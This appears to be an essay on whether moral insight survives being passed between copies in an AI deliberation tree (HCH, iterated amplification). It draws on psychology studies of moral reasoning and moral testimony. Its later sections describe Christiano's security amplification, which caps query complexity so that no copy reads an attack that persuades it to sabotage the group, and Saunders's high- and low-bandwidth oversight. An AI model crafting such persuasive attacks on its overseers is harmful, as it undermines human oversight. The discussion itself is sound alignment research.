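In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that the students did have reasons. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story was on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer scored about 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences scored 20. Someone who does not believe that an act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it.

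They then interviewed 28 others in much the way Haidt had. Of these, 21 condemned the siblings, and none changed their mind when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. The average number of reasons they chose from a list fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end, all 21 did not believe that the siblings would escape bad consequences. The researchers asked 17 of them about this inconsistency, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to withdraw them or had assumed they had to answer as if no harm were possible.

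Collins would call this kind of omission relational, since people had the reason but left it out because of the conversation. A node could lose its insight in the same way. If it is asked to assume that the parent will be happy in the care home, it may drop its point about deciding without the parent, thinking that the assumption rules it out. That point doesn't depend on whether the parent will be happy. Similarly, several of the reasons that Royzman's students gave up didn't depend on whether anyone was harmed. Some had said that incest breaks a moral rule whatever its results, yet most of them still declared themselves dumbfounded once they heard that nobody had been harmed.

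In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people with no reason of either kind. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still condemned the siblings. After an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, two changed one of their answers and another said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

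McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that people may endorse a reason they are offered without having based their judgement on it. They also noted that pointing out inconsistencies puts pressure on people, so an interview that removes three of four cases of dumbfounding is weak evidence that pressure caused them. They again found dumbfounding when they excluded only people who had both mentioned a reason unprompted and endorsed it. According to the slides, Royzman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the Heinz dilemma.

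Later studies find dumbfounding regularly, but at lower rates than the early accounts suggest. In new interviews for *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), 17% of responses were admissions of having no reason and 9% were bare declarations such as "it's just wrong". In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues gave people in several non-Western countries four stories each, with three arguments against condemning the act. Participants then chose between saying that nothing was wrong, that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a reason. Among 181 Indian participants, 49% said for at least one story that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The rate for each story ranged from 11% for Heinz to 26% for a man who pushes someone off a bridge to save five others.

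One of the stories given to their sample of 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, is similar to the care home case. A man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then does not. Most participants ended up saying that this was not wrong. Of the 66 who still thought it was, 22, or a third, could not think of a reason. That is a higher proportion than for the other three stories, even though the duty to keep a promise is one of the most familiar moral reasons. Some of the 22 may have wanted to avoid typing, because anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it in. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that people struggle to give reasons only when a story is strange and about a taboo.

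McHugh's explanation in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* is that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without discussing them, so they never learn why. If he is right, the node should do better with old people's care, which families often argue about. But the arguments it has ready will be ones it has heard before, and it needs to report something it has only just noticed.

The dispute over whether dumbfounded people really have reasons matters a lot for theories of moral judgement but less for a written message. If the writer has a reason but holds it back, the reader won't get it unless they can ask.

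### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people infer a plausible cause from theories they share with those around them. The reason they give may be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

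In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the one on the far left 12%, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also reported that outsiders who were told only about the situation tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave for their own behaviour.

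The agreement with outsiders is a problem for a deliberation tree. If a node explains its unease with a reason anyone would guess, such as "We promised", a fresh copy could have come up with everything in the message on its own. The retained share will then be close to zero, however sensible the message sounds.

Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had claimed too much. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters discovered the effect of position by comparing many shoppers, which no single shopper could do. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts quite accurately as they think them, but make errors when someone later asks them for causes. On this view, the node's running notes may be more reliable than the explanation it writes at the end. The notes might include a detail nobody would have guessed, such as "keep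 imagining the suitcase".

Stronger evidence that people invent moral reasons comes from a 2012 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg. They gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after people had rated them. When discussing their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* found that people were no more likely to reject a false answer if they saw it only after rereading the description, when their own intuition had had time to return.

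The trick shows that people can produce sincere arguments for a view they did not hold, but it doesn't show that their usual reasons are false. Some may have had no firm opinion to begin with. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that people noticed the switch about a third of the time on their own, but about 80% of the time when an interviewer first guided them back through the moment of choosing. A node writing alone has no trained, patient interviewer, so it has to ask itself the questions.

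### When writing changes the writer's view

In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a larger test. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the rest filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons, compared with 0.55 for those who had not.

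Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people write down whatever is easy to put into words and sounds like a good reason, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit the list. The listed features may have had little to do with their first reaction. In the care-home case, the node that writes about fees and nursing would come to approve of the plan in this way, and its message may then accurately report its new opinion.

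Rating jam is very different from making a moral judgement, and the sample was small. The experts' ranking also may not be the right standard for what someone likes. A later study by Wilson and colleagues measured participants' own satisfaction instead. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later. Earlier work by Wilson's group is somewhat reassuring, because analysing reasons mainly changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject. After hours of thought, the node might be harder to sway than the jam tasters were.

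Schooler found a related effect in memory, which he called verbal overshadowing. In his 1990 experiments with Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Those who had described his face in writing did worse than those who had not, by about 25 percentage points in one experiment. Polanyi's example of a pianist who stops playing when he attends to his fingers suggests a similar effect.

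Many psychologists doubted that the effect was so large, and Alogna and colleagues (2014) coordinated a replication in dozens of laboratories, with a plan fixed in advance. When people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the description reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the line-up, it reduced them by 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but its size depends on timing. The two versions differed in both the delay before the description and the gap after it, so they don't show which matters. The robber was also in every line-up, so describing him may have made people more cautious about choosing anyone rather than worse at recognising him.

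Even if overshadowing affects moral intuitions as it affects memory for faces, it would do limited harm in a tree. It affects what the writer can recognise afterwards, and a node that stops after reporting makes no more judgements. It could harm a node that writes notes halfway through and then returns to the case, or one that must answer a follow-up question from its state after writing. The jam effect is more serious because the writer's changed opinion goes into the message.

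### Can writing finish the thought?

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks a moral intuition is often indefinite until someone puts it into words. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he argued that when someone tries to express a confused sense of what matters to them, the attempt "does not leave its object unchanged". On this view, the node's unease may at first be about the whole plan, and no fact settles whether it concerns the broken promise or the missing conversation. When the node writes "nobody has asked", its unease comes to be about the missing conversation.

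If so, the change in the writer's view is an achievement, because there was no finished view to lose. Taylor still thinks that some formulations are faithful to what the person was trying to say and others distort it, and that people can deceive themselves about which is which. This makes it hard for the node to tell whether it is completing its thought or distorting it, as the jam tasters did.

The philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin thought people could check their words against a "felt sense", his term for a vague, bodily sense of a whole situation. In *Focusing* (1978), he describes a traveller who has a nagging feeling of having forgotten something. The traveller thinks of one sensible possibility after another, but the feeling stays. Then the traveller remembers some photographs they meant to bring, and the feeling eases at once, although it is too late to fetch them. The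 node could likewise write "we promised", notice that the unease is still there, and try other sentences until one relieves it.

The traveller is a poor example of an unfinished thought, because what they had forgotten was definite from the start, namely the photographs. In Gendlin's later and better example, a poet stuck for the next line rejects one line after another as wrong, although the right one does not exist yet. Most writers will recognise this, and it is probably the best reason to think that a felt tension can guide a writer before it has definite content.

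Experimental support for Taylor and Gendlin is indirect. A scale that grew out of Gendlin's work measures how far psychotherapy clients attend to and explore their feelings as they speak. In a 2017 meta-analysis of ten studies with about 400 clients, Pascual-Leone and Yeryomenko found that clients who scored higher tended to improve more, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Feeling better also doesn't show that a client has found the right words, because a flattering explanation can bring relief too. The node might feel relieved to write "we promised" just because that is easy to tell the parent.

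There is better evidence that explaining can improve understanding. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) had school pupils read a text on the circulation of the blood. Pupils prompted to explain each sentence to themselves improved by 32 percentage points on a test, compared with 22 for those who read the text twice. Unlike the node, though, the pupils had a correct text to work from. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder (2013) found that explaining can also hurt. People who explained why examples belonged to a category looked for one broad pattern, which made them slower to learn any exceptions to it. Morality has many exceptions too, so a node that arrives at "always ask the parent first" by writing may be clearer than before about most cases but worse at judging the case of the parent with dementia.

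Having the node judge the 20 new cases both before and after it writes would show whether writing helps. It would also correct a flaw in the retained share, which misses any understanding the node loses while writing if c is the node's score after writing. Suppose the node would have got 18 right before writing, but writing lowers its score to 14. The reader of its message also gets 14, and a copy that has read nothing gets 11. The retained share is then (14 − 11) / (14 − 11), or 100%. Measured against the node's score before writing, it is (14 − 11) / (18 − 11), or about 43%.

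## Does it help that the reader is a copy of the writer?

Suppose that when the person was eleven, the family moved to a flat and the parents gave the dog away while the child was at school. The dog had to go, and the child would have agreed, but nobody asked. The node working on the care home could write to its reader, "This is like the dog." A stranger would learn nothing from that, but a copy remembers the dog and may see within seconds that the trouble with the plan is that nobody has asked the parent.

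Two copies with a shared past may still read the same sentence differently, or even judge the same case differently. If a copy just takes another copy's word for a claim, it may not have understood the claim.

### How short could the message be?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, puts a lower limit on the length of a message. It measures length in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Let X be the writer's insight. The entropy of X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask to find out which insight it is, if they chose their questions as well as possible. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the same average for someone who already knows Y. Here Y is everything a fresh copy brings with it, including its memories and its moral sensibility. In symbols:

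H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

The sum runs over every combination of an insight x and a background y, where p(x, y) is the probability of that combination and p(x|y) is the probability of the insight given the background. The messages must average at least H(X|Y) bits, whatever code the writer and reader agree on.

A shared background Y can only lower the minimum average message length for an insight X, because H(X|Y) is never larger than H(X). But it can make a particular message longer, because an insight takes about −log₂ p(x|y) bits, which is a lot if the background makes the insight very unlikely. For example, if the writer has believed since childhood that promises to parents are sacred, a copy may need more words than a stranger would to realise that the writer now thinks otherwise.

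Usually, though, the saving is large. Suppose the copies share a million memories and the writer is equally likely to refer to any of them. Picking one out takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. From their guesses, he estimated that ordinary English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, because readers can predict much of what comes next. At that rate, 20 bits take between 15 and 33 characters, and "This is like the dog" is 20 characters long, counting spaces.

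A 650-character message, the limit in Ought's experiments, carries about 390 to 845 bits. Conveying the change in the node's view could take very few of them. If 20 features of a case can matter, there are 380 possible claims that one outweighs another, so identifying the right one takes fewer than nine bits.

The 650-character budget would run out if the node's new verdicts followed no pattern. Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million possible cases, and a list of roughly 23 to 54 unconnected exceptions would fill the message. But a person who thought about one care home for a few hours probably wouldn't find 54 unconnected exceptions. So the number of possible messages is not the bottleneck for most moral insights.

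Two other limits matter more. The first is that the calculation assumes the writer knows what X is, but many people in the experiment by Cushman and colleagues could not say what their judgements depended on. If the node mistakenly thinks its unease is about the promise, it will send a short, efficient message about the promise.

The calculation also assumes that writer and reader have agreed which words stand for which insight. Copies have such an agreement for everything that happened before they separated. "The dog" works as a cue because it refers to something from their shared past, when they were eleven. But they have no agreed cue for a state of mind that the writer first reached an hour ago and the reader has never been in. The writer has to describe that state using what they already share, and the reader has to reconstruct it from the description.

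Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, describe what a short reference needs to work. If Anne says "the man we met yesterday" to Pierre, she must have good reason to think he can pick out the man from what they both know. Pierre should also believe she thinks so. He may have met many people that day, but he knows Anne is unaware of most of them, which narrows the choice.

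Copies satisfy this condition better than any two people could, as long as the writer keeps track of when it learned each thing. After several hours, an idea from the morning can feel like something it has always known. The node might write "the suitcase problem", forgetting that it only began to see the suitcase as a problem at eleven o'clock. Even "the dog" might be misunderstood. The node has been thinking about people who decide things for others, so it remembers that nobody asked. A fresh copy may mostly remember missing the dog, and conclude that the parent will be homesick.

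### Notes to oneself

No one can experiment on copies, but people write notes that they later read themselves. In *"Inner Speech" and "External Speech"* (1968), Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer asked people to name colours, either for their own later use or for someone else. When people later tried to identify the colours from the names, they did best with names they had made up themselves, less well with names others had made up for another person, and worst with names others had made up for themselves.

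Fussell and Krauss found the same order in *The Effects of Intended Audience on Message Production and Comprehension* (1989), using abstract line drawings. People tended to write shorter and more figurative descriptions when they expected to be the reader. They later tried to match descriptions to drawings:

| Whose description the person read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Their own | 86% |
| Another person's, written for someone else | 60% |
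| Another person's, written for that person's own use | 49% |

The 37-point difference between the first and last rows suggests how much a private note depends on being read by its writer. Someone who sees a tangle of lines as a nun with an umbrella will probably see the nun again later, but a stranger given that description may look for the umbrella in a different drawing. A copy would share the habits of seeing that led the writer to that description.

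But people reading their own descriptions may also have remembered looking at the drawing as they wrote, which a copy can't do. The experiments don't separate the effect of this memory from that of the shared way of seeing, so 86% is probably too high for a copy. Testing people on their own descriptions once they have forgotten writing them would be closer to the copy's situation.

The readers also had the drawings in front of them and only had to choose one. They would surely have done worse if they had had to draw them from the descriptions alone. The node's reader is closer to that position, because nobody can give it a list of the possible insights about the care home to choose from. Seeing a nun in some lines is also not a moral judgement, so these figures support little more than a general expectation that a copy will understand a note better than a stranger would.

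Other people did 11 points better with descriptions meant for someone else than with private ones. This suggests that the node should write as if to someone else, because its reader was not there for the past few hours. The node may be tempted to write a private note instead, since the reader is in a sense itself.

### The same person, a week later

A tester might judge whether a message worked by how often the reader's verdicts match the writer's, but people don't always agree with themselves. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each one, someone could cause one death to save several people, for example by diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not".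 The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

Answers from the two weeks had an average correlation of 0.66. About half (49%) changed by at least one point, and 14% crossed the middle of the scale, switching between saying the character should act and saying the character should not. These reversals were rarely slight, averaging 3.6 points on a scale that spans six. They were most common for the gas dilemma (20%) and least common for the one about a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs (8%). Still, 46% of the participants never reversed an answer.

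These changes would be less troubling if they came from thinking about the dilemmas. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. If reasons had moved people, their new answers should have lasted, but those who had changed an answer in the first week were more likely to change again in the second. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and this group produced less than a fifth of the changes.

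Some of the instability may come from people answering an online survey carelessly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that real moral judgements could be steadier. But the instability isn't limited to trolley dilemmas. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral views and found all three similarly stable.

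Harder cases seem to be less stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as their number of dependent children and years on the waiting list. The researchers repeated six of the choices, twice in every session, and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The care home case is more like the difficult choices, because the promise conflicts with the nursing needs and the parent's say in the matter could favour either.

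If two copies differ as often as one person does from week to week, their verdicts will conflict on about 14% of such cases even when both have understood the same thing. A tester who expected a good message to produce perfect agreement would blame the message for differences it didn't cause.

The retained share is less affected by this, because it compares the reader with a copy that has not read the message. Suppose each verdict has a 7.6% chance of flipping at random, so that two copies with the same view disagree 14% of the time. In the earlier example, the expected scores of the writer, the reader and the copy without the message then fall from 18, 15 and 11 to about 16.8, 14.2 and 10.8. The retained share is still 57%, because random flips shrink both differences in the same proportion. But the writer's lead over the uninformed copy falls from seven cases to about six, so luck has more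 influence on a small test. In practice, the two differences also shrink only roughly in proportion, because verdicts flip more often on difficult cases than on easy ones.

Two copies that begin on the same morning may well agree with each other more often than one person agrees with themselves over a week, because the copies start out equally tired and in the same mood. This doesn't make them more reliable. If the person was angry with a sibling that morning, every copy may suspect the sibling's motives for proposing the care home, and agreement among even a hundred copies will show only that they started in the same state.

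Copies can also disagree because nodes above them put the question in different words. A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by a difference in wording or order that should not matter. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect on people who judged more than one version, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgements. One node might ask whether the child may break the promise, and another whether the child may arrange the care the parent needs. The copies could answer these questions differently even though the facts are the same.

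The node's insight may itself be one of these fluctuations. A week later, the person might look at the same plan and feel no unease, in which case even a perfect message would convey only a temporary mood. A tree can check for this more easily than a person can, by giving the care-home question to several fresh copies and seeing whether they arrive at the same unease without help. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the copies dated from different days and received the question in different words.

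### Whose judgement is the copy relying on?

Suppose the node's message is only "Do not arrange the move yet", and a fresh copy accepts it without knowing why. Many philosophers would find something wrong with one adult doing this on another's word. It seems fine to ask a friend which train to catch, but odd to accept that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so. Philosophers call accepting a moral claim on someone else's word moral deference, and they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it.

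Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a reliable friend can give someone knowledge, even knowledge of the reason, but not understanding, because nobody becomes able to explain a reason or apply it to new cases just by being willing to believe a friend. Hills also objects on grounds of character. According to Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony merely has access to one.

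The complaint about character is much weaker when the friend is one's double. People constantly rely on conclusions after forgetting the reasons for them. Someone may remember deciding, after a bad year, never to lend their brother money again, and stick to that decision without recalling exactly what happened. Few would say that this person has handed their conscience over to somebody else. A copy that accepts its double's verdict is in much the same position, except that it never had the experience that led to the verdict.

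The complaint about abilities still applies. If the brother's daughter asks for a loan, the person who has forgotten the reasons for the old decision can't tell whether it covers her. The brother's gambling would be no reason to refuse his daughter, but a quarrel caused by lending within the family would be. Similarly, a copy that has only the verdict on the move can't tell what it implies about the live-in nurse, however much the copy has in common with the writer.

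Some other objections to moral deference hardly affect HCH. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that both Hills and Sarah McGrath have argued that someone who acts on another's say-so does not act in a morally worthy way, even if they do the right thing. They may be right, but a node only answers questions, and its answers only need to match those the person would give on reflection. Nodes that deserve no moral credit can still produce such answers.

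Hills's argument doesn't imply that a copy should ignore the verdict. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, grants that testimony gives at best knowledge, but denies that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. The verdict gives a fresh copy with fifteen minutes good reason to doubt its first reaction and look for what the other copy might have seen.

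### Acting on a reason at second hand

Karen Jones and François Schroeter defend a larger role for testimony. They agree with Hills that testimony cannot pass on understanding, but think it can pass on a reason in a form people can act on. Tobias Steinig had objected that anyone who supplies a reason is arguing or teaching rather than giving testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, reply that whether it is still testimony depends on what the hearer does with the reason. A trade unionist may learn from a colleague that solidarity is a reason to strike now without seeing why solidarity outweighs everything else on this occasion. The unionist knows the reason but depends on the colleague's authority for its weight. One sign of this is that the unionist would not know what to do in a slightly different dispute.

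The node's reader could easily end up in this position. It reads that deciding without the parent would be worse than breaking the promise, believes it, and could repeat it to others, but doesn't see why it's true. Jones and Schroeter would say that the reader can still use the reason responsibly. They argue that moral communities have to make joint decisions as well as find out what is right, and not every member can be an expert on everything. An administrator on a university's disability committee may know little about disability and still have to sign the policy. If members accept only reasons they find convincing themselves, they take the attitude "convince me, or you must be wrong", and the committee makes no progress.

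Jones and Schroeter illustrate this with a dean on a committee hiring a philosopher. The philosophers agree on the best candidate, but the dean can't see the merit of the candidate's work and threatens to block the appointment. He thinks he is being conscientious, while the philosophers think he trusts his own judgment too much. A node near the top of a tree could make the same mistake. It receives reports from copies that have spent whole days on questions it will consider for a few minutes. If it discards every reason that doesn't convince it in those minutes, it wastes most of the tree's work.

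This argument carries over to copies only in part. Jones and Schroeter think that moral competence is patchy, so people need to defer to others who see what they miss. Someone with a good sense of justice in public life, for example, may be obtuse about justice in the family. A copy has the same blind spots as the person and can offer only the time it has spent on the question. If the person has never been able to see old people as having a say, days of thought by copies may not help. An overconfident person will probably also trust their copies too much.

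For the same reason, a tree differs from an ordinary committee. Jones and Schroeter point out that there is pressure to keep people involved in moral decisions, because those left out may be unable to endorse the result. In the care-home case, the parent has the strongest claim to be involved, but only the child is represented in the tree. The copies can conclude that someone should ask the parent, but they can't find out from one another what the parent would say.

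### When the reader already has the ability

Paulina Sliwa sees less of a gap between testimony and understanding. She argued in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that nothing is wrong with moral deference as such, and that people often do well to ask for moral advice, for instance when they suspect they are biased. This fits her later view, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong.

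Sliwa's account is the most encouraging of the three for HCH. The fresh copy has the same general ability to tell right from wrong as the writer, since it is the same person. It lacks a piece of knowledge about this case, which the message can supply. The copy can then use its own ability to work out what follows for the live-in nurse or the contract signed in the morning. A stranger with a poor sense of right and wrong might make little of the same sentence. Hills could agree that the copy will probably end up understanding, but she would add that it does so by its own effort after reading, which takes time.

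The remaining disagreement is about what happens during the fifteen minutes. If the copy can use a reason as soon as it believes it, one true sentence may be enough. If it has to see for itself why the reason matters, the sentence only tells it what to think about, and a copy in a hurry may never do that thinking. A tester could give the same message to two groups of copies, let one answer the new cases at once, and have the other first spend ten minutes imagining the evening when the parent finds out. Both groups would need equal time on the cases. The test would also need comparison groups without the message, because ten minutes of imagining might help even them.

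Sliwa's emphasis on first-personal experience gives a reason to expect the second group to do better. A reader who has not imagined that evening will take the sentence "they would feel that we had already packed for them" as just a prediction about someone's feelings. But the reader knows the parent's voice as well as the writer does and remembers finding the dog's basket empty, so it can imagine the evening if the message gives it a reason to try.

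## Does moral judgement survive when a question is cut into small pieces?

So far, the node writing about the care home has seen the whole case. In some versions of a deliberation tree, no node does. One copy answers a question about the promise, another answers one about the nursing, and a copy above them combines the answers. The two lower copies have the person's full moral sensibility, but they might never read anything that would make them uneasy.

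Wei Dai, a longtime participant in online debates about AI alignment, raised a similar problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). He was responding to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's plan for training an AI system, which is closely related to HCH. In IDA, a human overseer answers questions with the help of many assistants. An AI system then learns to give the same answers by itself, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

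### Knowledge that only a whole question calls up

Wei Dai's argument starts from translation and goes roughly like this:

1. A translator learns from whole sentences in context. Much of what they learn sits in connections in the brain that they cannot inspect, so they can use it only by reading the kind of sentence they learned from.
2. If each translator sees only a fragment of a sentence, nobody has the input that calls this knowledge up, and the translation gets worse.
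3. Helping someone with a request may depend on knowledge of the same kind. The helper has to work out what the person means, form a picture of what they are like, and balance the request against their values and their need to stay in control. People can't say how they do most of this.
4. Cutting the request into small pieces therefore removes the input that would call this knowledge up as well.
5. A system built from people who see only small pieces will take requests too literally, and will misread some of them without realising it.

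This argument holds even if each node is as good as the original person. A hundred excellent translators with one word each will produce a worse translation than any one of them with the whole sentence. Adding more copies or allowing longer reports doesn't help, because a node can't report something it had no chance to notice.

Wei Dai was writing about what he called corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to a user and keeping the user in control. Extending his argument to moral judgement in general requires a further premise, that people sometimes have to consider the whole case to tell right from wrong. He came close to this premise in the comments, where he said that people learn values by a process they do not understand, and that whatever an AI system improvises to replace that process may work much less well.

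The boxcar stories that Cushman and colleagues used give some support to the idea that moral judgement can be lost when a question is cut into small pieces. In both stories, someone pulls a lever that saves five people from a boxcar but drops a man in front of it. Evan drops the man to slow the boxcar down, while Dennis does so only as a side effect of diverting it. People who read the whole stories judge Evan more harshly. But if one node in a tree reads only that a lever drops a man in front of a boxcar, and another reads only that five people survive, the tree has to give Evan and Dennis the same verdict, because those pieces are the same in both stories.

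A tree could avoid this by asking whether the man's death is what saves the five. But most of the explanations in that study left out the difference between means and side effect, so many people would not know to ask. Most did include the difference between action and omission. If these results carry over, splitting a question should badly damage some moral distinctions and have little effect on others.

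### Why keep the pieces small?

Christiano accepted small pieces for the sake of security. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are supposed to help, such as a clever argument that convinces a copy to sabotage the group. A large group can cope with copies that go wrong at random, since few will do so at the same time. That protection fails against an argument that convinces every copy that reads it. Security amplification means organising copies so that the group is harder to attack than any one of them.

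He hoped to do this by making sure that no copy ever reads anything complicated enough to be an attack. To measure how complicated a query Q is, he imagined someone asking him to make up a query at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If the copies can break every question into pieces simpler than k_A, each piece is safe to read, and an attack on the whole group has to be more complex than k_A. Organising such groups into larger groups should raise the limit again. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected people to find a better one.

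Splitting a question does not always make it simpler by this measure. Christiano supposed that half the time he would make up a query by imagining a larger question and picking one of its N sub-questions. For a sub-question Q′, this gives

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum runs over every larger question Qᵢ that could have led to Q′. It follows that Q′ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question makes up at most 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so the sub-question has to lose about five bits of information about its origin. Someone who reads it should have at least 32 equally likely guesses about the larger question.

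The sub-question "When may someone break a promise to a parent?" passes this test easily, because it could come from a question about a funeral, an inheritance or a religious upbringing. The test would reject "May I move my parent into the home I promised never to use, now that the suitcase is packed and nobody has told them?", which could hardly come from any other situation. The test therefore favours sub-questions that leave out the details that caused the unease.

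This drawback is hard to avoid in ethics, because material that improves someone's moral judgement can look much like material that corrupts it. A sibling's long letter about the parent's nights alone might help a node understand what is at stake, or it might manipulate the node into approving the move, and a length limit keeps it out either way.

### High and low bandwidth

The answer depends greatly on how small the pieces have to be. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass everything else on unread.

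Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰. He was not sure where between those sizes attacks would start to appear. The lower figure is based on how much people could test. Ten people who each wrote a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a working year, and if they deliberately looked for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance.

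Saunders calculated that 10⁸ possible inputs (about 27 bits) correspond to about 10 words of ordinary English, and 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) to about 38. The larger size already worried Christiano, and the 650-character messages in Ought's experiments carry several times as much information. People who exchange such messages are therefore working at high bandwidth, even if it feels cramped to them.

| | High bandwidth | Low bandwidth |
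|---|---|---|
| What one overseer reads | As much as they can in 15 minutes to a day | About 10 to 38 words |
| What they contribute | Common sense and tacit knowledge | Responses that someone can check in advance |
| Main danger | One corrupted copy corrupts others | Nobody can use knowledge that depends on the whole question |

At low bandwidth, someone could list the overseer's response to every permitted input and replace the overseer with that list. Saunders therefore thought that in low-bandwidth IDA, people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI system would learn the result rather than learn to reason from people. If he is right, the overseer's moral sensibility affects a low-bandwidth tree only through their reactions to phrases of a few words.

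High-bandwidth oversight preserves much more of the person's judgement, but each additional copy increases the chance that one goes wrong and spreads the problem to others. Saunders became more nervous about iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) when he realised that Christiano was mainly optimistic about the low-bandwidth version. People who liked IDA because the overseers would use common sense were thinking of the high-bandwidth version.

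### The care home in two pieces

Suppose a copy at the top of the tree splits the care-home question in the obvious way. One node reads only that the child promised never to use a care home, and has to say when it is all right to break such a promise. It answers that the promise binds unless the parent releases the child or a serious need outweighs it. Another node reads only a list of the parent's medical needs, and answers that the parent needs nursing day and night, which the family can't provide.

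Both answers are sensible, but neither node can notice that the family is deciding without the parent. The node with the promise doesn't know that a plan already exists, and the node with the medical list has no reason to think about who is making the decision. The first node comes close, because a parent can't release someone from a promise without a conversation. But its answer also allows for a serious need, and the second node has just reported one. Together, the two answers seem to permit the move without any conversation.

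The copy that receives these answers could still notice the problem if it can go back to the full description of the case. It may then feel the unease itself, but that unease would come from its own reading, not from either answer. Splitting the question only saved it some work on promises and nursing.

A copy that has only the two answers can't tell whether the parent has agreed to the move or knows nothing about it. It may still ask what the parent thinks, since it is a copy of someone who cares about such things. But the answers fit together well, so it has little reason to look for missing information. At low bandwidth, it might not read the answers at all. It could hold a pointer to each one and ask another node whether the first permits what the second requires, and that node would say yes.

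The nodes can reduce the loss by imagining what they haven't seen. One commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that a person who sees a single word could think of sentences in which it would be ambiguous, though they wouldn't know whether any resembled the real one. The node with the promise could likewise add, "If nobody has asked the parent, that may be worse than breaking the promise." The copy above would then know what to check. This depends on the node thinking of that possibility among many others. A copy of this person might well do so in 15 minutes, but couldn't fit the warning into a ten-word message.

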